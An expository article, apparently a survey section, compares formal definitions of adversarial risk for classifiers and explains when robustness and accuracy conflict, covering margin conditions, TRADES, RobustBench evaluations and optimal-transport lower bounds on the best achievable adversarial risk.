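# Definitions of adversarial risk and whether robustness and accuracy conflict

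## Background: four ways to count an adversarial error

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "spam". Adversarial risk is the probability that an opponent can make the classifier err by changing the input slightly. Researchers had studied such opponents in spam filtering for years, but interest grew sharply after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could change the label a neural network gave an image. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

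On an ordinary input, a classifier errs when its prediction differs from the true label. Once an opponent has changed the input, there are two inputs, each with its own prediction and true label, and researchers have compared these in at least four ways. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that papers often leave the choice implicit, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, regret that some papers use one term for different notions. Researchers have long disputed whether a classifier that resists such changes has to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the answer depends on which comparison they use. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, think the field should agree on how a robust model ought to behave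 before asking whether robustness and accuracy conflict. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, adds that confusion between the definitions has led to claims that only look contradictory.

### Standard risk and the worst-case adversary

Suppose a distribution $D$ produces inputs $x$ together with labels $y$, and write $h(x)$ for the label that a classifier $h$ assigns to $x$. The standard risk of $h$ is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed input from this distribution:

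$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

The lowest possible standard risk can be above zero because labels can be noisy. If 70% of the patients with a certain scan have a disease and 30% do not, any classifier that sees only the scan will be wrong about at least 30% of those patients. A classifier that predicts the most probable label at every input is called a Bayes classifier. Its standard risk, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve, is called the Bayes risk. A distribution can have more than one Bayes classifier, because the choice of label doesn't affect standard risk where two labels are tied for most probable or where inputs never occur. That choice can affect adversarial risk, since an opponent may move an input to such a place.

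The definitions are easiest to state without noise, so we assume for now that every input $x$ has exactly one true label, $c(x)$. We call $c$ the true rule. It is then a Bayes classifier, and the Bayes risk is zero.

The adversary sees $x$ and may replace it with any $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$, the budget. The set of permitted replacements is the perturbation ball:

$$B(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le \varepsilon\}.$$

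Here $d$ is a metric on inputs. For images, the usual choices are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers. For bit strings, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Robustness is always relative to the chosen metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a norm and a perturbation radius in its definition of an adversarial example. It describes the move from ordinary to robust training as going from being correct at the observed points to being correct on a whole neighbourhood of each.

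A worst-case measure counts an input as a failure whether its ball contains one bad point or many. This suits an intelligent opponent much better than it suits random noise. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that reads medical scans, which might be fully robust on 80% of scans but often fail under random equipment noise on the other 20%. Patients would then be better off with a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an average over random perturbations as a complement to adversarial risk.

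The adversary also has no computational limits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, allow it full knowledge of $h$, $c$ and $D$, and count an input whenever a bad $x'$ exists, even if nobody could feasibly find it. In practice, researchers can only run the attacks they have. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the robust accuracy they report is an upper bound on the real figure, because a stronger attack may be found later.

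### Four comparisons

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares $h(x')$ with: the classifier's prediction at the original input, $h(x)$; the true label of the original input, $c(x)$; or the true label of the perturbed input, $c(x')$.

Comparison with $h(x)$ gives **prediction-change risk**:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\exists x'\in B(x): h(x')\neq h(x)].$$

This formula does not include the true label. Szegedy and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the predicted label. Such measures are appealing because they isolate stability from correctness. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness is orthogonal to accuracy, and adds that this makes them separate objectives, not conflicting ones. The drawback is that a useless classifier can get a perfect score.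 Wang and colleagues mention a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction, which no perturbation can change.

Comparison with $c(x)$ gives **constant-in-the-ball risk**:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\exists x'\in B(x): h(x')\neq c(x)].$$

The name comes from Gourdeau and colleagues. To avoid an error, the classifier has to output one constant label, the original input's, throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call the same quantity corrupted-instance risk, treating $x'$ as a damaged copy of $x$ and the task as recovering the label of $x$. Anyone with a labelled dataset can use this definition, since the only true label it needs is the one that came with $x$. It also works with noisy labels, with $y$ in place of $c(x)$. These conveniences probably explain much of its popularity. The usual benchmark figures are based on this risk. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential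 misalignment* defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that keep their correct label at every point of the ball, which is one minus this risk. Adversarial training, the standard way of making a network robust, searches for the worst perturbation of each training input and then adjusts the network to reduce its loss there, measured against the original label.

Constant-in-the-ball risk counts an input as an error if $h$ mislabels the unperturbed input or changes its prediction somewhere in the ball, as Chowdhury and Urner (2021) observe in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. It is therefore never lower than standard risk or prediction-change risk, and never higher than their sum.

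Comparison with $c(x')$ gives **error-region risk**, which Gourdeau and colleagues call exact-in-the-ball risk:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\exists x'\in B(x): h(x')\neq c(x')].$$

The error region is the set of all inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and the adversary succeeds by pushing $x$ into it. If the change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong. The true rule always has an error-region risk of zero, because its error region is empty. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this definition. However, evaluating it requires the true labels of points that no dataset contains, and Wang and colleagues say it is typically not measurable. For the same reason, Liu defines it for completeness but works with the corrupted-instance version.

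The remaining definition places a restriction on the adversary. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, start from a reference classifier $g$, which for images might be the human visual system, and allow only perturbations that leave the label of $g$ unchanged. The **label-preserving adversarial risk** is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{\substack{x'\in B(x)\\ g(x')=g(x)}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[h(x')\neq g(x)]-\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq g(x)]\Big)\right],$$

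where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term removes mistakes that $h$ makes without any help from an adversary, which Suggala and colleagues treat as ordinary classification errors. An input therefore adds to this risk only if $h$ agrees with $g$ at $x$ and disagrees with it at some nearby $x'$ that $g$ puts in the same class. When $g$ is the true rule, every such input also counts as a failure under the other three definitions, so this risk is always the lowest of the four (or tied for lowest).

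Small differences between variants of this idea change how many errors are counted. Diochnos and colleagues say that Suggala and colleagues require both $h(x')\neq c(x)$ and $h(x')\neq c(x')$. With two labels, this is equivalent to holding the true label fixed, but with three it is not. If the adversary turns a cat picture into a real dog picture and $h$ labels it "horse", both inequalities hold even though the true label has changed. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires an adversarial perturbation to keep the true label, but it does not subtract the errors $h$ makes without an attack. If $h$ is already wrong at $x$, leaving $x$ unchanged therefore counts as a successful attack.

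### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which prediction-change, constant-in-the-ball and error-region risk coincide. Initial correctness requires that $h(x)=c(x)$ for the inputs that the distribution produces, and truth proximity requires that $c(x')=c(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball. Initial correctness makes comparing $h(x')$ with $h(x)$ the same as comparing it with $c(x)$, and truth proximity makes that the same as comparing it with $c(x')$. When both conditions hold, the label-preserving risk (again with $g=c$) also equals the other three, because its restriction excludes nothing and its subtracted term is zero.

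It is easy to see how much damage a partial failure does. Prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risk can differ by at most the standard risk of $h$, so for an accurate classifier the choice between them hardly matters. Constant-in-the-ball and error-region risk can differ by at most the probability that the true label varies somewhere within the ball around $x$. That probability has nothing to do with $h$. It is a fact about the true rule, the distribution and the budget, and it equals the true rule's own constant-in-the-ball risk. If it is negligible for photographs at the usual budgets, then for photographs the whole argument over definitions is about bookkeeping. (The margin condition, which comes up in the next section, is a requirement of this kind.)

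Diochnos and colleagues think both conditions are reasonable for images that look alike to a human and that the classifier gets right to begin with. They also show that the definitions can give very different results in other settings, using the monotone conjunction, a rule that outputs 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Inputs are random strings of bits, the adversary flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips an attack needs. If the learned rule has $|h|$ bits on its list and the true rule has $|c|$, the average number of flips needed to change the learned rule's prediction is $|h|/2+2^{-|h|}$. The average number needed to make it wrong about the perturbed input is at most $1+\min(|h|,|c|)$.

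If the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 4, the learned rule withstands about 50 flips by the prediction-change measure but at most 5 by the error-region measure. An attacker need only set the four bits that matter to 1. The true answer is then 1, but the learned rule nearly always still outputs 0, because dozens of irrelevant bits on its list are 0. The prediction-change measure misses this error because the prediction stays the same. The corrupted-instance measure makes the rule look just as robust, since it also grows with the length of the learned list. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Find-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces such over-long lists for a large set of target rules.

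### A narrow band

A smaller example lets us compare all the definitions. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$. The true label is $+1$ on the band $[0,0.1]$ and $-1$ everywhere else, and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.1$. We evaluate two classifiers, the true rule and one that always outputs $-1$. The true rule is also the reference classifier for the label-preserving risk.

| | True rule | Always $-1$ |
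|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0 | 0.05 |
| Prediction-change risk | 0.15 | 0 |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 0.15 |
| Label-preserving risk | 0 | 0 |

The whole interval has length 2, so a stretch of length $L$ has probability $L/2$. The true rule changes its output somewhere in the ball around $x$ whenever $x$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.2$. The adversary can reach the band from just outside it, and can leave it from anywhere inside because the band is only 0.1 wide. That stretch of $x$ values has length 0.3, so its probability is 0.15. The true rule makes no initial mistakes, so its prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risks are equal.

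The lazy classifier never changes its output, so its prediction-change risk is 0. Its risk measured against the original label is 0.05 with or without an adversary, because it is wrong only on the band. Its risk measured against the perturbed input's own label is much higher, because the adversary can move any $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.2$ into the band, where $-1$ is the wrong answer. Its label-preserving risk is 0 because label-preserving perturbations cause no mistakes beyond those it already makes without an adversary. Under the variant in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, which does not subtract those existing mistakes, this risk would be 0.05.

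Constant-in-the-ball risk and error-region risk thus rank the two classifiers in opposite orders. The lazy classifier is three times as good as the truth under constant-in-the-ball risk, but under error-region risk it fails on 15% of inputs and the truth fails on none. Prediction-change risk is also lower for the lazy classifier, and label-preserving risk is the same for both.

The reversal depends on the budget. For small $\varepsilon$, the true rule's constant-in-the-ball risk is $2\varepsilon$, because points in a stretch of length $2\varepsilon$ around each edge of the band count as errors. The lazy classifier's risk is 0.05 for every budget. The two risks are equal at $\varepsilon=0.025$, a quarter of the band's width. Below that, the true rule has the lower risk under both definitions.

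### Three claims that go by one name

The word "trade-off" covers at least three claims in this literature. One is that no classifier minimises both standard risk and adversarial risk. Another is that the optimal adversarial risk, the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk that any classifier can reach on a distribution, exceeds the Bayes risk. A third is that the networks people train lose standard accuracy when made robust. From here on, "trade-off" means only the first claim, for whichever adversarial risk is under discussion.

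The narrow band has a trade-off in this sense under the constant-in-the-ball definition. A classifier with standard risk 0 must match the true rule almost everywhere, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.15, while the lazy classifier's is 0.05. No classifier does better than 0.05, because labeling even one point of the band robustly requires outputting $+1$ on an interval of length 0.2, which causes errors on inputs outside the band with a total probability of at least 0.15. Under the error-region definition, the same distribution has no trade-off, because the true rule's standard risk and adversarial risk are both zero.

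An optimal adversarial risk above the Bayes risk does not by itself show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose $x$ is still uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the true label is $+1$ for every $x\geq 0$ and $-1$ for every $x<0$. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the true rule now fails on inputs within 0.1 of zero, which have probability 0.1. Each $x$ between $-0.2$ and $0$ has the opposite true label from $x+0.2$, and the midpoint $x+0.1$ lies in both balls. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two inputs. Any classifier must therefore fail on at least half of the inputs between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so none can have an adversarial risk below 0.1. The adversary raises the lowest achievable risk from 0 to 0.1, but the true rule attains both minima.

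A gap between the optimal adversarial risk and the Bayes risk is not on its own evidence of a trade-off, but a trade-off under the constant-in-the-ball definition does imply a gap, as long as some classifier attains the optimal adversarial risk. Suppose there were no gap. The standard risk of that classifier cannot exceed its constant-in-the-ball risk, which would equal the Bayes risk, so the classifier would minimise both risks and there would be no trade-off.

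What happens to trained networks is a separate, empirical question. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use "trade-off" both for a drop in accuracy that they measured and for a theorem about a distribution they constructed, on which near-perfect standard accuracy forces near-zero robust accuracy. The measurements alone would not support a claim about all classifiers, because the drop could be due to the limited family of functions, the finite data or the imperfect optimiser used in training. Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training depended on the amount of data. With few training samples it improved standard accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but with more data the benefit faded and then reversed.

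The loss persists in recent models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With this budget, no robust model beats its ordinary counterpart on unperturbed images, and the accuracies of directly matched pairs differ by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. But with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, some robust models match or exceed the ordinary reference model's accuracy of 99.44%.

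## The case for keeping the original label, and when it produces a trade-off

The robust accuracies in those comparisons all come from checking a network's answers against the label of the unperturbed image. There is a good argument for this, which is that a perturbation can change how an input looks without changing the correct answer. If a customer writes a cheque for 300 dollars and a leaking pen smudges the 3 until it looks like an 8, a machine that reads 800 has made a mistake, because the customer settled the amount when writing it. Similarly, a message that advertises fake watches is still spam after its sender has misspelled half the words to get past a filter.

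In both cases the correct label is the original's, as the corrupted-instance definition assumes. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) cites Feige and colleagues (2015) and Madry and colleagues (2017) as earlier users of this definition. If the damage can make a 3 and an 8 look identical, no machine can read both correctly, and the resulting errors are a real consequence of working with smudged cheques. A trade-off between robustness and accuracy is therefore consistent with this view.

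The definition also makes learning possible where error-region risk rules it out. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) gives an example using bit strings whose first two bits always agree. The true rule copies either the first bit or the second. Training data can't reveal which, because both rules give the same label to every string that occurs. But an adversary who flips the first bit makes the two rules disagree, so whatever classifier the learner outputs, its error-region risk is at least 1/2 under one of them. Gourdeau proves more generally that if a learner gets only random labelled examples and no information about the distribution, it can robustly learn a class of rules in the error-region sense only if the class has one rule, or two rules that differ on every input.

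In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that learning guarantees for constant-in-the-ball risk can hold for every distribution. Their approach inflates the training sample by adding every point in the ball around each training input as an example with the same label. This step would be invalid under the error-region definition, since the true label might change inside the ball. The guarantee doesn't ensure low risk. In the two-bit example, no classifier can have a constant-in-the-ball risk below 1/2 if both labels are equally common. But the learner does gain a target it can estimate from the data it has.

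### From training to benchmarks

Adversarial training rests on the same step. In symbols, it tries to solve

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the network's numerical score and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the score moves away from the label. The label $y$ stays fixed while $x'$ varies, so the search for the worst $x'$ needs only the network and the training example. If the label could change with $x'$, the search would need a second model to supply it.

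Benchmarks keep the original label too. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers. It uses the two budgets mentioned earlier for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These budgets come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. If it does, scoring against the original label gives the same result as scoring against the true label.

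Checking every point in a ball is computationally intractable for large networks, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. Two of them follow the gradient of a loss, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

This is still the standard evaluation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Auto-ART* (2026) tests its own methods on ten entries from the March 2026 leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench's ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images. One of them, a Swin-B model, correctly labels 79.1% of the images when they are unperturbed, 55.6% under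 the gradient attack PGD100, and 53.1% under AutoAttack. Its constant-in-the-ball risk on this sample is therefore at least 46.9%.

### Splitting the robust error

Part of that 46.9% has nothing to do with an adversary, because the network mislabels 20.9% of the images before anyone touches them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two parts. They call standard risk the natural error and constant-in-the-ball risk the robust error, and write

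$$R_{\text{rob}}(h)=R_{\text{nat}}(h)+R_{\text{bdy}}(h).$$

The last term is the boundary error, the probability that $h$ labels the original input correctly but gives another label somewhere in the ball:

$$R_{\text{bdy}}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)=y\ \text{and}\ \exists x'\in B(x): h(x')\neq y\big].$$

The name reflects that such an input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the classifier's decision boundary, where its output switches from one label to another. The equation is exact because $h$ mislabels each failing input either from the start or only under attack. Prediction-change risk would not give an exact sum, since it also counts changes in prediction on inputs that $h$ already mislabels.

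This lets us estimate the boundary error from a leaderboard, as the gap between accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under attack. For the Swin-B network the gap is 26 percentage points. Averaged over the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* compares at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the natural error is 12.5% and the gap is about 34 points. Even the most robust of those models has a natural error of 6.4% and a gap of 18.3 points. These gaps are lower bounds on the boundary error, so most of the robust error of networks trained to be robust still comes from images they classify correctly when unperturbed.

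Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method, TRADES. One term in its objective penalises natural error. The other, which doesn't use the label, penalises the difference between the network's scores at $x$ and at the worst $x'$ in the ball. A tuning parameter sets the balance between the two terms. A version of the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against roughly 2,000 submissions.

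This tuning parameter matters most if reducing one error increases the other. Zhang and colleagues constructed a distribution where this happens, as Tsipras and colleagues had done earlier. Let $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and divide the interval into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The labels alternate from stripe to stripe, starting with $-1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ there are ten stripes, five of each label. The two classifiers to compare are the Bayes classifier, which predicts each stripe's label, and one that always outputs $+1$.

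| | Bayes classifier | Always $+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error (standard risk) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error (constant-in-the-ball risk) | 1 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier makes no natural errors. But its output changes from each stripe to the next, and the stripes are 0.1 wide, so every point is within 0.1 of the next stripe and the adversary succeeds everywhere. The constant classifier is wrong on the five negative stripes, but its output never changes, so the adversary can't cause any more errors.

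No classifier has a robust error below 1/2, by the same midpoint argument as in the earlier example with a single threshold. Each $x$ in the first stripe has the opposite label from $x+0.1$ in the second, so any classifier fails on at least one of the two. The same pairing works for the third and fourth stripes, and so on. The trade-off is extreme, because a classifier with no natural error has to follow the stripes almost everywhere and so has a robust error of 1. If we instead compared each prediction with the perturbed input's own label, the risk would be 0 for the Bayes classifier and 1 for the constant one.

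Ordinary rules can behave much like the contrived-looking stripes that match the adversary's budget. Gourdeau considers monotone conjunctions on uniformly random bit strings, with an adversary who may flip one bit. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when four particular bits are all 1. The true rule fails whenever one flip can change its output. This happens if all four bits are 1, which has probability 1/16, or if exactly one of them is 0, which has probability 4/16, so the rule's constant-in-the-ball risk is 5/16. A classifier that always outputs 0 fails only on the 1/16 of strings whose label is 1. Gourdeau proves that the true rule does worse than this constant classifier for every non-constant monotone conjunction. For parity functions, where flipping any relevant bit changes the label, the true rule's risk is 1.

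### Why a margin removes the trade-off

In all of these examples, the label changes within reach of the adversary. Suggala and colleagues asked what happens when it doesn't. They studied the classifiers that minimise

$$R_{\text{nat}}(h)+\lambda\,R_{\text{bdy}}(h),$$

where $\lambda\geq 0$ is the weight on errors that only the adversary causes. (They define the second term as the increase in error under attack, measured against the original label, which is the boundary error under another name.) At $\lambda=1$ the sum is constant-in-the-ball risk itself, and Suggala and colleagues note that most work on adversarial training uses this value. The minimum is over all measurable classifiers, so the results don't depend on the size of a network or the amount of data.

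The margin condition requires that some Bayes classifier $\eta$ satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B(x):\eta(x')\neq\eta(x)\big]=0.$$

In other words, $\eta$ has a prediction-change risk of zero. Theorem 3 of Suggala and colleagues states that every minimiser of the joint objective is then a Bayes classifier, for any $\lambda$.

The proof for error counts uses the fact that $\eta$ gives one label throughout the ball around almost every input. The adversary therefore cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the boundary error of $\eta$ is zero. Its natural error is also the lowest possible, because $\eta$ is a Bayes classifier. Since $\eta$ minimises both terms, any other classifier with the same total must also have the minimum natural error, which makes it a Bayes classifier too. There is therefore no trade-off at $\lambda=1$.

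Noise in the labels doesn't affect the argument. If 30% of the inputs in some region have the less probable label, $\eta$ is wrong about them with or without an adversary, so they add to its natural error and its boundary error stays at zero. The same conclusion holds in Theorem 2, which compares predictions with $\eta(x)$, the most probable label, instead of the noisy $y$.

Training a network minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of errors, so Suggala and colleagues also proved both theorems for the logistic loss, a common choice. This version also assumes that the probability of label $+1$ stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2 at almost every input. The score that minimises the logistic loss then favours the more probable label by at least a fixed amount. Wherever a classifier's score falls short of that amount, shifting it slightly towards the more probable label lowers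 the expected standard loss. Under the margin condition, this shift doesn't increase the adversarial part, so a classifier that falls short cannot be a minimiser.

If the margin condition holds, larger networks should make it easier to combine accuracy and robustness, because a richer family of functions contains better approximations to a Bayes classifier with a margin. Suggala and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by varying the number of units per layer, using small perturbation budgets so that the condition would hold at least approximately. As the networks grew, ordinary training produced a lower sum of standard and adversarial risk, and adversarial training produced a lower standard risk. The theorem predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the margin condition because larger networks might improve on both measures for other reasons. Suggala and colleagues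 also caution that the explanation holds only if risks measured on a finite sample behave like those of the whole distribution.

### What changes without a margin

Theorem 4 covers the opposite case, where no Bayes classifier meets the margin condition. Beyond some weight $\lambda_0$, the minimisers of the joint objective are then no longer Bayes classifiers.

The proof compares every Bayes classifier with one that always outputs $-1$. Let $p$ be the greatest lower bound, over all Bayes classifiers, on the probability that the classifier's output changes somewhere in the ball around an input. At such an input, the Bayes classifier is right with probability at least 1/2, and whenever it is right the adversary can make it wrong. Its boundary error is therefore at least $p/2$, and its joint objective is at least $\lambda p/2$. The constant classifier has no boundary error and a natural error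 of at most 1, so its joint objective is lower than that of every Bayes classifier once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/p$. The argument requires $p > 0$, which doesn't follow from each Bayes classifier having some inputs near its boundary, because there can be infinitely many Bayes classifiers.

This theorem does not by itself establish a trade-off between standard risk and constant-in-the-ball risk, because that depends on what happens at $\lambda=1$, and a large $\lambda$ weights an error under attack far more heavily than an ordinary error. The single-threshold example from the previous section, where the label changes at zero and the budget is 0.1, shows the difference. The true rule has no natural error and a boundary error of 0.1, so its joint objective is $0.1\lambda$. Moving the threshold to 0.1 gives a classifier that mislabels the inputs between 0 and 0.1, which have probability 0.05. The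 adversary can still cause errors on the inputs between 0.1 and 0.2, which have the same probability, so the new joint objective is $0.05+0.05\lambda$.

At $\lambda=1$ both classifiers reach 0.1, the lowest achievable value, so there is no trade-off even though no Bayes classifier has a margin. For any $\lambda$ above 1, the shifted threshold does better because it turns half of the errors under attack into ordinary errors, which now carry less weight. (The proof's bound, $2/p$, would be 20 here, which is far from tight.) A trade-off therefore requires the margin condition to fail, but that failure alone isn't enough to produce one. In the striped example, by contrast, the constant classifier does better than the Bayes classifier for every $\lambda$ above 1/2, including $\lambda=1$.

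Suggala and colleagues illustrated both theorems with a synthetic dataset. Inputs are spread uniformly over two squares in the plane, with sides of length 2 and centres at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. In the right-hand square the label is $+1$ with probability 0.7 and $-1$ with probability 0.3. In the left-hand square the probabilities are reversed. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.3. The squares are 2 apart, so a classifier that switches its output halfway between them has a margin of 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ metric. A classifier that switches at the edge of the right-hand square has the same standard risk but no margin, which is why the condition requires only that some Bayes classifier have a margin.

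They drew $10^5$ training samples and minimised the joint objective over linear classifiers, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Up to $\varepsilon=1$, the classifiers had a standard risk of 0.3, as Theorem 3 predicts. Above $\varepsilon=1$, the standard risk could exceed 0.3, but only when $\lambda$ was large. When $\lambda$ was small, the minimiser stayed Bayes-optimal even though the adversary could move points across the margin.

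A rough calculation with error counts shows why. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, the adversary can push a quarter of all inputs across the halfway line. The Bayes classifier labels 70% of those inputs correctly without an attack, so its boundary error is 0.175 and its joint objective is $0.3+0.175\lambda$. A constant classifier, which gives up on one square, has no boundary error but a standard risk of 0.5, so it has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.14. Even if the adversary could push every input across the line, the Bayes classifier's boundary error would rise only to 0.7, so for $\lambda$ below about 0.29 it beats the constant classifier at every $\varepsilon$. The experiment used a smooth loss, so its crossover points need not match these figures.

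The weight $\lambda$ also mattered on photographs. Suggala and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. As $\lambda$ increased, adversarial risk fell and standard risk rose, and a weight of 2 gave a slightly lower joint risk than the customary 1. The network had only a quarter of the usual number of units in each layer, so standard risk might have risen because the network's capacity was limited, not because the images failed the margin condition. Suggala and colleagues left open whether benchmark images satisfy that condition at the budgets researchers normally use.

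## How optimal transport gives the lowest possible adversarial risk

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so the margin condition is hard to check directly. The optimal adversarial risk is easier to estimate, because researchers can bound it using only the distances between inputs of different classes. It also limits the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A classifier that attains the optimal adversarial risk can't have a standard risk above that value, so its standard accuracy is lower than a Bayes classifier's by at most the difference between the optimal adversarial risk and the Bayes risk.

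*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved an exact formula for the optimal adversarial risk with two classes. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof of a similar result. The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible.

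### Pairing inputs from opposite classes

The midpoint argument from the single-threshold example works in Euclidean space of any dimension. If two inputs of opposite class are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of them.

To get a bound for a whole dataset, we have to avoid counting the same error twice. Suppose class 0 has inputs at 0, 4 and 5, class 1 has inputs at 6, 9 and 12, and the budget is 1.5. Two pairs of inputs from opposite classes are within $2\varepsilon=3$ of each other, 4 with 6 and 5 with 6. Both pairs contain the input at 6, so one error can account for both. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at the point 7 misclassifies the input at 6 but is correct throughout the ball around each of the other five. The optimal adversarial risk on this dataset is therefore 1/6.

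In general, the number of unavoidable errors is the largest number of close pairs that share no inputs. Each such pair causes at least one error, so no classifier can make fewer. König's theorem, a classic result about graphs, implies that some classifier makes no more. According to the theorem, the largest number of non-overlapping close pairs equals the smallest number of inputs we must delete to leave no close pairs. After the deletion, the balls around the remaining inputs of class 0 don't touch the balls around those of class 1, so a classifier can label every ball correctly. For finite sets of inputs, Bhagoji and colleagues describe their theorem as essentially equivalent to König's.

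### Couplings and transport cost

With infinitely many possible inputs, we pair up probability instead of individual points. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of inputs in class 0 and class 1, and assume for now that the classes are equally common. A coupling of $p_0$ and $p_1$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(x_0,x_1)$ in which $x_0$ has distribution $p_0$ and $x_1$ has distribution $p_1$. If $p_0$ were a heap of sand and $p_1$ a hole of the same volume, a coupling would be a plan for how much sand to move from each spot in the heap to each spot in the hole.

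There are usually many such plans, and a cost function lets us compare them. The transport cost of a coupling is the average cost of its pairs, and the optimal transport cost is the lowest average that couplings can reach. If the cost of a pair is the distance between its two points, this gives the well-known earth mover's distance. For adversarial risk, we instead charge nothing for a pair within $2\varepsilon$ and 1 for any pair farther apart, however far that is. The optimal transport cost is then

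$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x_0,x_1)\sim\pi}\big[d(x_0,x_1)>2\varepsilon\big],$$

which is the smallest share of each class that has to go without a close partner. The optimal adversarial risk is

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big].$$

In the dataset of six inputs, one third of each class has a close partner. That gives $D_\varepsilon=2/3$ and an optimal adversarial risk of 1/6, as before.

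One half of the proof is the midpoint argument again. Take any classifier $h$ and any coupling. Whenever $x_0$ and $x_1$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, $h$ fails on at least one of them, so

$$\Pr_{x_0\sim p_0}[h\text{ fails on }x_0]+\Pr_{x_1\sim p_1}[h\text{ fails on }x_1]\ \ge\ 1-\Pr_{\pi}\big[d(x_0,x_1)>2\varepsilon\big].$$

The left-hand side is twice the constant-in-the-ball risk of $h$, because the classes are equally common. Every coupling therefore gives a lower bound on the risk of every classifier, and the optimal coupling gives the largest such bound, $\frac12[1-D_\varepsilon]$.

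### Why no better bound is possible

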